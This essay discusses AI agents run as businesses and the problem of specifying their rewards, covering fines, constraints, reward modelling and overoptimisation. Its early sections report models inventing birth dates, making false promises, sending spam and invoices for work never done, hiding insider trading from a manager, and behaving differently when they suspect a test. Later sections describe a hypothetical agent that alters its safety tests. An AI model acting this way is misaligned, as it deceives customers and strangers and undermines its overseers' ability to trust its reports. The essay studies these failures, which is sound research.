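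Even so, Fable 5.2's businesses were not necessarily close to success. All 12 sales in the test came through Google advertisements, and Fable turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, against a typical rate of about 4% for businesses run by people. At 4%, and assuming the extra orders cost nothing to fulfil, the same spending would have brought in about $1,640. Fable would have finished first but still lost $14 on average. Its prospects also depended on what it sold. A builder who needs one energy-code report will probably need another, while a family that orders funeral programmes may not return for years.

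The score also left out the cost of running the models, which Andon hasn't published for this test. In the vending simulation, a year costs $810 in fees with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol, so deducting fees would cut Astra's $1,087 lead by $706.

The models behaved differently here too. Gemini 4 Neon needed less help than the others, but it twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it didn't yet have. Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false date. With three days and five businesses per model, there is too little data to estimate how often each model behaves this way.

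### Is this just ordinary business?

Some readers of Andon's reports object that people do these things every day. Commenters on Hacker News, a technology forum, asked why models should meet a higher standard than people, and argued that the operator should set the ethical limits. The objection is reasonable for hard bargaining. Andon itself treats asking for a low price as normal negotiation and objects only when the model invents a price history. The objection is less persuasive for promising a refund and keeping the money, or for fixing prices, for which people can go to prison. An operator who wants to set the limits also has to know what a model will do when its instructions don't mention them.

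Another objection, that Andon's instructions invited cheating, is probably partly right. They said to do whatever it takes and warned that only the balance matters, which may sound like permission to cheat. Wording also mattered in the pricing game with language models. But it can't explain everything, because GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.7 took the same test and behaved very differently.

Cruder experiments with milder instructions have also produced misconduct. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the model was told to grow a small iPhone app business as much as possible. It had $350, a computer and 24 hours. It made some legitimate improvements to the app, but it also lied and sent spam. It ended with $250.50, no new revenue and 66 users, up from 61.

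Pressure may also contribute. In *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (2023), Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had GPT-4 act as a stock trader for a struggling company whose manager wanted better results. The model often traded on an illegal insider tip and then hid the reason from its manager. It did so less often when the researchers reduced the pressure. A study at NeurIPS 2026, a large machine-learning conference, also looks at agents under financial pressure. A model running a vending machine with $500 and a daily fee is under some of this pressure from the first day.

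All of these models were also told to pursue profit, rather than trained with profit as the reward. Calvano's programs did learn from profit alone, but they could only choose among 15 prices.

### Do the models think it is real?

A model that believes it is in a simulation may see no harm in cheating, since no real customer would go without a refund. Andon's researchers thought this was part of the reason for Opus 4.6's behaviour in February, because the model had worked out that the business was not real. If so, the simulation would make models look worse than they would be in a real shop.

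Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) provides some evidence against this. Seven models each got $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible, and they dealt with real people for 72 hours. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it. It then sent strangers invoices totalling $12,431, mostly for work it had never done. Nobody paid, and Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices. Grok 4.5 collected the addresses of about 780 job seekers from a web forum and spammed them. Most of the agents were asleep most of the time, one of them for more than 40 hours in a row.

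These models may still have suspected they were being tested, but the people who received the invoices were real. Two of the worst incidents involved contacting strangers, which MMM-Bench prohibited. The models and tasks also differed, so the comparison doesn't show how much difference that rule made.

A model can also become more cautious when it treats its task as a test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 identified its test as Vending-Bench 2 and recalled details of the research paper about it. The model treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It placed only small orders, which didn't qualify for wholesale prices, and paid about 40% more than other models for the same goods. It made $9,628 and came twelfth, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took the lead from Astra with $16,484. Andon says that caution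 was only part of the reason for the low score.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured the effect of suspicion more directly. The task contained a deliberate opportunity to cheat, and Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of attempts. When the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The work covers a single task, and the post describes it as very tentative.

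So awareness of a test could push the results in either direction. A model that thinks the business is a harmless game may cheat more than it would in real life, while one that thinks somebody is grading its honesty may cheat less. Developers could help by reporting how much difference this awareness makes. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes Anthropic for doing only half of this for Claude Mythos 5.2. The company examined the model's internals during its safety audits and found that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43% of the transcripts, up from 32% for Opus 5. But it said little about whether those choices were better or worse than the ones the model would otherwise have made.

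## Why not list everything that matters and forbid the rest?

Andon Labs' vending-machine score did not penalize lying to suppliers, so the obvious fix is to add a penalty. If the penalty is too weak, the designers can set a strict limit instead. If the limits have gaps, they can try to list everything that matters before the system starts work.

### A fine is a price

Suppose a system that sells used delivery vans finds a defect in one of them. Hiding the defect raises the price by $10,000. The owners deduct $50,000 from the system's score if they discover a hidden defect, and they discover one in ten. Hiding it therefore raises the score by $10,000 − 0.1 × $50,000 = $5,000 on average, and a system that maximises its average score will hide it.

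The penalty deters only if the penalty times the chance of detection exceeds the gain. With a $50,000 penalty, the owners would have to catch more than 20% of hidden defects. They could also raise the penalty, but the system may be able to affect how often they catch it.

| Penalty | Chance of detection | Average gain from hiding the defect |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 10% | $5,000 |
| $50,000 | 5% | $7,500 |
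| $200,000 | 10% | −$10,000 |
| $200,000 | 4% | $2,000 |

Under the higher penalty, the system earns more by being honest about defects than by hiding them, until it finds a way to cut the chance of detection from 10% to 4%, perhaps by selling vans on days when nobody inspects them. The higher penalty also makes evasion more valuable, because each percentage point off the chance of detection is worth $2,000 to a system that hides defects, compared with $500 under the lower penalty.

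A fine can backfire even when nobody evades it. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied Israeli day-care centres where a teacher had to stay after closing time because some parents collected their children late. After the centres introduced a fine, significantly more parents came late, and lateness did not fall when the centres dropped the fine. According to the usual explanation, summarised in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, the fine turned extra care into something parents could buy and crowded out their sense of obligation.

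A program trained from scratch on a score has no sense of obligation for a fine to weaken. A language model may have something similar, because it has learned from human writing that lying to a supplier is wrong. A fine of $100 per lie might weaken it by suggesting that the owners don't mind lies as long as the fine is paid. This is a guess based on a study of parents. It fits Anthropic's finding that telling a model it was acceptable to cheat changed what else the model learned from cheating, but that experiment did not include a fine for cheating.

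### Limits instead of prices

A constraint is a condition the system must meet, so no amount of profit can buy an exception. In a constrained decision problem, the designers count a cost separately from the reward and set a limit d:

maximise the average total reward, subject to average total cost ≤ d

For the can-collecting robot, count each rescue as 1 toward the limit d. If d is zero, the best policy is to recharge whenever the battery is low, and the designers never have to decide how many cans a rescue is worth. If they allow one rescue per 100 steps, the best policy is to search on a low battery about 11% of the time, which uses the whole allowance to collect an extra third of a can. When a limit applies to an average, training will use all of the allowance if doing so increases the reward at all.

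Constraints can also select results that no set of weights can. The clinic's balanced plan scored 4 for speed and 4 for care, and it lost to one of the extreme plans under every weighting. An owner who requires a care score of at least 4 and then maximises speed gets the balanced plan.

In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) point out that designers can't easily check whether any fixed penalty would give the result they want without first solving the constrained problem.

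One common way to train a system under a constraint uses a penalty that changes during training:

new penalty = old penalty + step size × (cost − limit), but never below zero

Suppose the designers limit a shop to 5 complaints a week and the step size is 0.1. A week with 25 complaints raises the penalty per complaint by 2, and a week with 3 complaints lowers it by 0.2. The system trains on its reward minus the current penalty. The penalty keeps rising until complaints fall to 5 a week, so the designers don't have to choose its size themselves.

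With a fixed penalty, designers have to work out for themselves how large it should be. Ramirez and colleagues describe a neural network in which at least half of the adjustable numbers had to be zero. Finding a penalty that came close to this target without overshooting took seven full training runs, whereas a constrained method can get there in one. The researchers also argue that it is easier to hold people to a limit. A company that lets its model give a few unsafe answers visibly breaks a limit of zero, whereas it could allow the same answers by lowering a penalty, which would look like routine tuning.

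They don't recommend constraints for mere preferences, and they accept that a system may meet a constraint in training and violate it on new data. A manager faces a further difficulty, because the training process can only count violations that somebody records. A ban on hidden defects removes the need to set a penalty for each one, but it still relies on a proxy. In practice it bans only the hidden defects that inspectors find, so the van seller can comply by avoiding the inspectors.

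### Repairing the cleaning robot

Osei tried this kind of repair on the simulated robot that covered dirt with a rug. The new penalty was 1 each time the robot covered dirt, plus 1 if it finished an episode still holding a load. Training subtracted twice this penalty from the reward. Covering dirt raised the sensor's count by 1 but led to a deduction of 2, so it now reduced the total reward.

| | Trained on the sensor | Trained with the cost signal |
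|---|---|---|
| Clean-looking cells at the end | 23 | 23 |
| Loads delivered, out of 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Uses of the rug | 2 | 0 |

The repair removed the rug and got half the dirt into the bin, although the sensor gave both robots the same score. Strictly speaking, the repair was a fixed penalty, not a constraint. It worked because the program detected every offence and the penalty was twice the gain.

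Osei also derives what a strict limit would guarantee. Every load of dirt that leaves the sensor's view ends up in the bin, under a rug or in the robot's hold. The cost signal counts the last two, so

rise in the sensor's count = loads delivered + total cost

If the count rises by 4 and a hard limit caps the cost at 1, the robot must have delivered at least 3 loads. Osei proved this but did not train a robot under the hard limit.

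Besides adding the penalty, Osei took half of each batch of training data from recordings of honest cleaning, because a robot acting at random will often cover dirt by accident but will rarely pick up a load, carry it to the bin and empty it. In an earlier version, newer experience gradually overwrote the recordings, and the robot's deliveries fell back towards their old level. The penalty made honest cleaning the better choice, but the robot also needed to keep seeing examples of it. Osei didn't train a robot on the recordings without the penalty, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

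It is also unclear whether both exploits disappeared, as Osei claims. The accounts for the repaired robot's final run show a cost of 1 with no use of the rug, so by the definition of the cost, the robot must have ended the run holding a load. But it may simply have run out of time, since an episode lasts 40 steps.

Osei could write the cost signal because both exploits were known. If the robot could also push dirt behind a cupboard, where the sensor couldn't detect it, the count would rise by 1 with no delivery and no cost. The equation would then fail, and training would favour hiding dirt there. As Osei notes, the result depends on there being exactly three places for the dirt to go, and nobody has a comparable list for a business.

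In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) imagine a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software. Its reward depends on the number of outages and whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can patch any failure they have identified, but argue that there are too many possible failures to list and exclude in advance.

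### Why contracts survive their gaps

People who write contracts have the same problem, but they still do business. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The promise looks complete, but the parties presumably didn't mean to require delivery after a hurricane had destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas.

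Economists have several explanations for gaps in contracts, and most of them carry over to rewards. The parties can't think of everything, and thinking of more takes time and money. They leave out some things because a court couldn't observe or verify them, much as designers leave out goals that no known training method can handle. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that wrong rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

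They then ask why gaps do so much less damage in contracts. Suppose a firm pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and a vase is in her way. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around the vase anyway. She knows that the firm might charge her for the damage or dismiss her, that other employers might hear of it, and that she would feel ashamed. Courts, customs and common sense have in effect added a term about vases to her contract. A robot with the same reward per box knocks the vase over, because nothing outside the reward affects what it does.

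A general rule against disturbing things can't replace these implied terms. The boxes might contain medical equipment that injured patients urgently need, in which case breaking the vase wouldn't matter. Or the vase might be sacred to the patients, who believe that breaking it would make their recovery less likely. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that writing a community's norms into a system is as impossible as writing a complete contract. They propose building systems that can work out how a community would judge an action and count its disapproval against the action.

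Since they wrote this in 2018, language models have improved much more at predicting a community's judgement than at giving it weight in their decisions. Claude Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing might be illegal, but this didn't reliably change what it did, whereas a human manager who knows the law also risks prison for breaking it.

The day-care fine fits this account. Gneezy and Rustichini argue that people usually add penalties to contracts that are incomplete. Before the fine, parents and teachers had presumably left the consequences of lateness unspecified, and they relied on good manners instead. An explicit penalty can replace an implied term that was working better.

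Economists also have a remedy that avoids lists, which is to sell the business to its manager. The manager then bears every consequence that affects the firm's value, including those nobody wrote down. For an AI system, this would mean rewarding broad results as well as the task. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a system that labels photographs for a social network might also be rewarded for advertising revenue, staff recruitment and the absence of bad publicity, since an offensive label would probably harm all three. This would catch some omissions, but only those that eventually hurt the company, and the effect of a single label on recruitment would be very hard to detect.

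### A complete list with the wrong weights

Suppose the designers did manage to list everything they care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's results about omitted goals would no longer apply, but the system could still trade the goals off badly. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, give the example of a restaurant system that cares about both the number of meals and the customers' satisfaction. With invented numbers, it might have three options:

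| Meals served | Satisfaction | Score if a point of satisfaction is worth 10 meals | Worth 30 meals | Worth 40 meals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 180 | 340 | 420 |
| 200 | 5 | 250 | 350 | 400 |
| 300 | 0 | 300 | 300 | 300 |

All three scores reward more meals and happier customers, but a designer who sets the weight at 10 instead of 30 gets 300 meals that nobody enjoys.

Cross and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the system can't improve an option on one goal without doing worse on another, then some score that rises with every listed goal ranks that option first, however little the owners like it. A complete list therefore guarantees only that the system won't choose an option that is worse than another on every goal. A constraint helps if the owners know what they can't accept. For example, a minimum satisfaction of 5 would rule out the third option under any weights.

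A score can be right about almost every situation and still rank the worst one highest. In the paper's example, a system controls two railway switches, which gives four possible settings, and one of the four makes two trains collide. A score can match the railway's own values for the other three settings and still rank the collision first. With 20 switches there are 2²⁰ settings, about a million, and an error about just one of them can still put the worst setting first.

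Such scores exist, but Cross and colleagues don't show that training is likely to produce one. Most single mistakes among a million settings would do no harm, because a mistake does harm only if it gives a terrible setting the highest score. The concern is that a system that searches all million settings will find such a mistake if there is one.

### How many bits does a safe reward need?

The labels for the 60,000 training digits contained about 199,000 bits of information. Marklund and colleagues ask how many bits it would take to specify a safe reward for an open-ended job. In their model, the designers send the system a message about what they want. The system builds a proxy reward from the message, learns exactly how the world works, and then picks the policy with the highest proxy reward. An outcome is a complete record of what happens, and its true value lies between −1 and 1. The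 reward depends only on the outcome, not on how the system brought it about.

The answer depends on three quantities:

- V, the safety threshold, is the average true value that the designers insist on.
- b, the baseline, is roughly the true value that the system would achieve by maximising a reward that had nothing to do with what people want. More exactly, it is the average of that value plus half its standard deviation.
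- p, the attainability, is the chance that a capable system could bring about a particular outcome if it tried. The theorem uses the highest such chance for any outcome, averaged over the ways the world might turn out to be.

The theorem states that a reward that meets the threshold must contain at least this much information about the true objective:

bits ≥ (1/p) × [V log₂(V/b) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − b))]

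A simple case shows where the formula comes from. Suppose every outcome is either safe, with a value of 1, or unsafe, with a value of 0, and one outcome in a hundred is safe. The world will be in one of a million situations, and each outcome is possible in only one of them. The designers have to write the reward before they know which situation it will be. The system will pick the possible outcome with the highest reward, so the reward has to work as a contingency plan with a good choice for each situation.

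A reward chosen at random would lead to a safe outcome 1% of the time. To raise this to 50%, the designers must supply at least 2.33 bits per situation, which is the value of the square brackets for V = 0.5 and b = 0.01:

0.5 × log₂ 50 + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99) = 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33

For a million situations, that makes about 2.3 million bits. The table shows how the total changes with the other two quantities.

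| Baseline b | Attainability p | Minimum information for V = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 in 100 | 233 bits |
| 0.01 | 1 in a million | 2.3 million bits (291 kilobytes) |
| 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in a million | 499 million bits (62 megabytes) |
| 2 to the power of −8 trillion | 1 in a million | 4 × 10¹⁸ bits (half a million terabytes) |

The amount in the second row is about twelve times the information in the digit labels, and a company could collect that much. If people supplied it by choosing between pairs of outcomes, each choice would convey at most one bit. At a minute per choice, 2.3 million bits would take one person at least 19 years of full-time work, and the 499 million in the third row would take more than 4,000 years. No method could collect the amount in the last row.

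Marklund and colleagues think real jobs are like the last row. In their coding example, describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and the contingency plan might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But the formula depends on how much information it takes to pick out a safe outcome, which can be far less than it takes to describe one. For example, a full record of a shop's year might fill a terabyte, mostly with details such as the order in which customers arrived. If one possible year in a hundred is acceptable, picking out an acceptable year takes under seven bits, however long the records are.

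The theorem therefore doesn't establish that a safe reward is impractical unless someone shows that the baseline is extremely small. The same team has since become more cautious about baselines of this kind. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) report that an early version of the theorem paper defined catastrophe by the results of pursuing an unrelated goal. They now call that definition "problematic" because it relies on knowing what a system with such a goal would bring about, which isn't obvious.

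They replace it with two other reference points. One is the value people would get if nobody deployed the system. The other is the value of a course of events that is unrelated to people's wishes and as simple as possible to describe, such as a world arranged at random. In a small example, these values are 7.8 and 0, so a system that achieves 3.9 has destroyed half the value people would have had without it.

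The new paper uses the building game Minecraft to argue that the lower reference point is catastrophic. Twelve symbols of code are enough to describe a completely random world, and a program that short seems very unlikely to describe a city anyone would want. This supports the idea that good outcomes are rare in a world that people have spent a long time improving. The paper contains definitions but no new bound on the number of bits, so it doesn't supply the missing estimate of b.

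### When one judgement covers many outcomes

The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Under that assumption, a designer who explained that a fire in the shop on Monday would be bad would have to explain it again for Tuesday, which people plainly don't have to do. In the extreme case, if a 1,000-bit rule determined the value of every outcome, the designers could convey all those values by sending 1,000 bits, no matter how many situations there were.

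Marklund and colleagues recognise this limitation and prove a second theorem that allows some generalisation. The theorem assumes that outcomes fall into known groups, and that all outcomes in a group have the same value. Knowing one group's value still gives no information about the others. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the chance that a capable system could reach at least one outcome in a group.

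They expect this to make little difference because, they argue, similar outcomes are usually about equally attainable. If the outcomes in a group are either all possible or all impossible, reaching the group is exactly as hard as reaching one particular outcome, and the minimum stays at 2.3 million bits.

The result is very different if each outcome in a group becomes possible independently of the others. In the table, the baseline is still 0.01, and each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being possible.

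| Outcomes in each group | Minimum if they are possible together | Minimum if they are possible independently |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 million bits | 2.3 million bits |
| 1,000 | 2.3 million bits | 2,330 bits |
| 1 million | 2.3 million bits | 4 bits |

With a million independent outcomes in a group, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them is possible, so the designers hardly need a contingency plan. Real outcomes fall between the two columns. If a parcel has to reach a customer, a flood may block the van, the bicycle and the post at once, but a flat tyre stops only the van. How outcomes generalise is therefore another assumption about the world, and the size of the bound depends on it as much as on the baseline. Marklund and colleagues call their version of generalisation extreme and leave other forms to future work.

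The bound also applies only when designers fix the reward in advance and a very capable system then maximises it. Marklund and colleagues prove that a much shorter message is enough for a system under the right limits to do better than an untrained one, and they suggest that designers keep updating the reward while the system works. Parties to a contract do something similar when they leave a gap and plan to renegotiate. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that a powerful system that expects a new reward might withhold information from its designers to keep the old one.

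## Can the reward be learned from people instead of written?

A shop owner who can't define a good week can often look at the results of two weeks and say which was better. Reward modelling builds a reward from such judgements. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed it for tasks that don't come with a score, and gave running a business as one example. A reward model learns from people's feedback what the system should achieve, and the system learns how to achieve it through reinforcement learning.

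### From choices to a score

In the usual version, training has three steps.

1. People look at pairs of results and choose the better one in each pair.
2. The designers fit a reward model to these choices. The model gives every result a score, r.
3. The designers train a policy to raise that score. The reward model can score millions of results that nobody has looked at.

The second step needs a rule that connects scores with choices. Most designers use one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

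chance that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose the model gives a steady week a score of 3, and a week with record sales and ten complaints a score of 1. The difference is 2, so the model predicts a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.88 that the owner will prefer the steady week. If the owner does, the cross-entropy loss is 0.13. If the owner picks the record week, the loss is 2.13, and training moves the two scores closer together. If the owner prefers one kind of week to another 75 times in 100, the model will end up scoring them about 1.1 apart.

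The formula treats disagreement between people as indifference. If one owner always prefers the steady week and another always prefers the record week, the model gives both weeks the same score. Leike and colleagues set aside the question of whose preferences a system should follow.

With reward modelling, the owner doesn't have to define a good result or know how to produce one. The reinforcement learning algorithm works out which of a thousand decisions made the week go well. Leike and colleagues assume that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate a result than to produce it, but this often isn't true of management decisions such as opening a second shop. They propose using systems trained with reward modelling to help people evaluate the next system, which works only if the helpers' own rewards were good enough.

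People also judge only what they can see. An owner comparing two months of van sales will prefer the month in which the system hid a defect if the only visible difference is the higher price. In a well-known example, a robot hand trained with human feedback learned to look as if it was grasping a ball without actually grasping it.

Developers have used reward models to train general-purpose assistants, a task with many goals. A good answer has to be accurate, clear and safe, and people can weigh these qualities without naming them.

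### How far can a system push a learned score?

The learned score is still a proxy. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as a system optimises more strongly for it. Human judgements were too expensive for this, so they used a large reward model's scores as the truth instead. They had this model label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on most of them.

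One way to optimise for a score is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. A larger n means more optimisation pressure. The team measured how far this moves the system from its original behaviour as a distance d, where d² = log n − (n − 1)/n. The true score followed the formula d(α − βd), where α and β depend on the reward model. The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

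| Answers to choose from | Distance d | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Choosing from 100 answers gives a better result than choosing from 60,000, although the proxy score is higher with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after tests with up to 1,000 answers, then used it to predict the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, but its formula has log d in place of the second d.

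Random errors in the reward model can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, and quality and noise vary equally. Each extra point of proxy score then brings half a point of true quality on average, so quality is lower than a high score suggests but still rises with it. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the training comparisons. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher even when the extra length no longer helps.

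Methods that skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on people's choices have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods well. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the problem and may have made it worse.

More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a law for the best improvement a system can achieve over its starting policy:

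improvement ∝ √(the smaller of log M and K)

Here M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted distance from the starting policy, on the scale of d². When comparisons are the limiting factor, doubling the improvement requires quadrupling log M, so a team with 1,000 comparisons would need 1,000⁴, or a trillion. Under this law, K should grow only as fast as log M, which limits how much optimisation a given dataset can support.

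They tested the part about comparisons using between 600 and 300,000 of them, again with a large reward model in place of people. Improvement grew far more slowly than the number of comparisons, M, or its square root. The exact formula is less certain because, for the smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation and log M explained 99.0%. The pattern held when they added noise that changed a third of the labels.

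Both teams measured the gap between a learned score and the judge it imitates, but not the gap between that judge and what people want, a limitation that Gao and colleagues point out. The judge also gave each answer a single overall score, so the experiments don't show which goals suffer first when there are several. Aouad and colleagues chose among existing answers or reweighted them rather than training a policy.

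### Rubrics, AI judges and partial credit

Designers can also write a rubric, a list of what a good answer contains, and have a language model check answers against it. A rubric for a shop's replies to complaints might give 3 points for the correct refund, 3 for inventing no facts, 1 for an apology and 1 for staying under 150 words. The language model marks each item, and the reward is the total.

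A rubric is easier to inspect and correct than a reward model's unexplained score, but it can still omit things or weight them badly. This rubric gives 5 points out of 8 to a short, polite, factually correct reply that refunds the wrong amount. The judge can also be wrong, as the weak AI judge of medical answers increasingly was.

A model can learn the wrong behavior even when the judge marks every item correctly. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to follow two instructions at once, one of which might be to start the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed. The other gave 1 point for following both and 0 otherwise. When one instruction was much easier at the start, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach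 it both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. In some cases, partial credit taught both instructions and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

This is a direct test of a reward with more than one goal, but it had only two, and a program could check both. A shop's rubric might have the same problem if answering emails promptly is easy and treating suppliers fairly is hard.

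### Why a wrong reward can be better than the right one

Shang and colleagues explain the result by how training shifts probability between answers. In the simplest version of their model, the push on each answer is

its current probability × (its reward − the average reward)

Suppose a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a starting probability of 10%. The best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1%, and everything else earns −1. The average reward is −0.818, so the pushes are:

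- Mediocre answer: 0.1 × 1.618 = 0.162
- Best answer: 0.001 × 1.818 = 0.0018

Training pushes the mediocre answer up 89 times as hard as the best one. Once the mediocre answer dominates, the average reward is close to 0.8, and changing would add little to it. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay in reaching the best answer can be arbitrarily long if that answer is rare enough at the start.

Now suppose the designers mistakenly give the mediocre answer a reward of −1. Training no longer gets stuck on that answer and goes straight to the best one, so it is faster even though the reward is less accurate.

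Other mistakes make little difference. If an answer's reward is wrong but still below the starting average, training usually moves away from that answer anyway. A wrong reward for an answer that the system almost never gives also has little effect, but only for a limited time, because the proof requires a smaller starting probability the longer training lasts. The boat that circled in a lagoon presumably did so rarely at first too.

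Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how useful a reward model will be. The standard test of accuracy counts how often the model ranks the better answer first. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models and compared each reward model's accuracy with how much the true score improved. The correlation was below 0.4 and sometimes negative. They designed new measures that ignore some of the harmless mistakes. These usually predicted the results better, but the correlations stayed below 0.4, so a reward model still needs testing with the policy that will train on it.

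### The case for optimising less

If designers can't get a reward right, they can have the system pursue it less hard. Suppose a shop's system can choose among 10,000 plans, of which 5,000 are good and each worth 1 to the owners, 4,999 are dull and worth 0, and one is an exploit worth −10. The proxy reward scores the good and dull plans correctly but gives the exploit 3.

The system starts by choosing plans at random, then weights each plan by e^(λ × proxy score), where λ is the optimisation pressure. This weighting is the best trade-off between raising the proxy score and staying close to the starting policy.

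| Pressure λ | Chance of the exploit | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.11% | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.95% | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 7.1% | 1.10 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 81% | 2.63 | −7.96 |

At a pressure of 2, a reward that is badly wrong about one plan still raises the true value by more than half, but at a pressure of 5 the same reward has disastrous results.

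Marklund and colleagues prove that some gain of this kind is always possible in their model. However few bits the designers supply, there is a proxy and a level of pressure at which the system does better on average than the best policy chosen blindly. The only other condition is that the best blind choices sometimes turn out to differ in value. The theorem doesn't give the size of the gain or a way to find the right pressure. In the table, the owners can see that 2 is better than 3 only because they know the true values. The result is purely theoretical, and nobody has tested it on a task with many goals.

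Designers limit how hard a system optimises a learned reward by penalising distance from a trusted policy or by ending training early. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, the two methods had much the same effect. The true score depended on how far the policy had moved, and the penalty only made it stop moving sooner. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings. The experiments also used a single overall score.

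The right penalty depends on how good the proxy is. Laidlaw and colleagues start from the correlation r between the proxy and the true reward under the trusted policy, and a stronger correlation allows a weaker penalty. Liu and colleagues, who train against the worst true reward that fits the correlation, prove this guarantee:

true improvement ≥ r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(D − g²)

Here g is the gain in proxy reward, and D measures how much the new policy's mix of situations and actions differs from the trusted policy's. Rewards are measured in standard deviations under the trusted policy. If r is 0.6, g is 1 and D is 1.25, the true reward improves by at least 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. If D is 2 instead, the lower bound is −0.2, so the true reward may fall despite the same gain in the proxy.

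Liu and colleagues tried both methods on simulated tasks with several goals, including the pandemic task, whose proxy leaves out political cost. Their main method lost little performance when they judged it on goals missing from the proxy, while a variant that assumed a known list of goals did worse on those goals.

This is the best evidence that limiting optimisation can protect goals nobody put in the reward, but a business may not meet the method's two conditions. The designers need a trusted policy to stay close to, which an established shop might take from its managers' records but a new business wouldn't have. They also need to know the correlation, which depends on the unknown true reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The values they kept ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin.

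### Systems that keep asking

The alternative to limiting a system is to keep updating its reward while it works, as Marklund and colleagues suggest. People could correct the system as they watch, or it could ask about outcomes it is unsure of.

Whether the system should ask the owner depends on how unsure it is. Suppose a deal with a new supplier is worth 10 if the owner approves of the supplier's methods and −40 if not, and answering a question takes 1 unit's worth of the owner's time.

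| Chance that the owner approves | Sign without asking | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | −5 | 6 |
| 99% | 9.5 | 8.9 |

Asking is better whenever the chance of disapproval is above 2.5%. The bank's machine passed doubtful cheques to a person for the same reason. A system that is confident and wrong is dangerous because it won't ask.

Fresh feedback should also delay overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same amount of reinforcement learning into k rounds, and training a new reward model before each, would raise the final true score by β × d × log k. With β = 0.25 and d = 10, each doubling of the number of rounds adds 1.7. The calculation assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last and that the distances add up, and the team hadn't tested the prediction.

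A system can also act on its uncertainty about the reward without asking anyone. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reduces the reward wherever several value estimates disagree or human raters disagree. This cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% in small grid worlds and simulated robots, with artificial raters instead of people. Neither kind of task resembles a manager's mix of goals. The method also assumes that the reward is most wrong where disagreement is greatest. Raters who all see the same misleading sales report will agree, so their ratings won't cause the method to reduce the reward.

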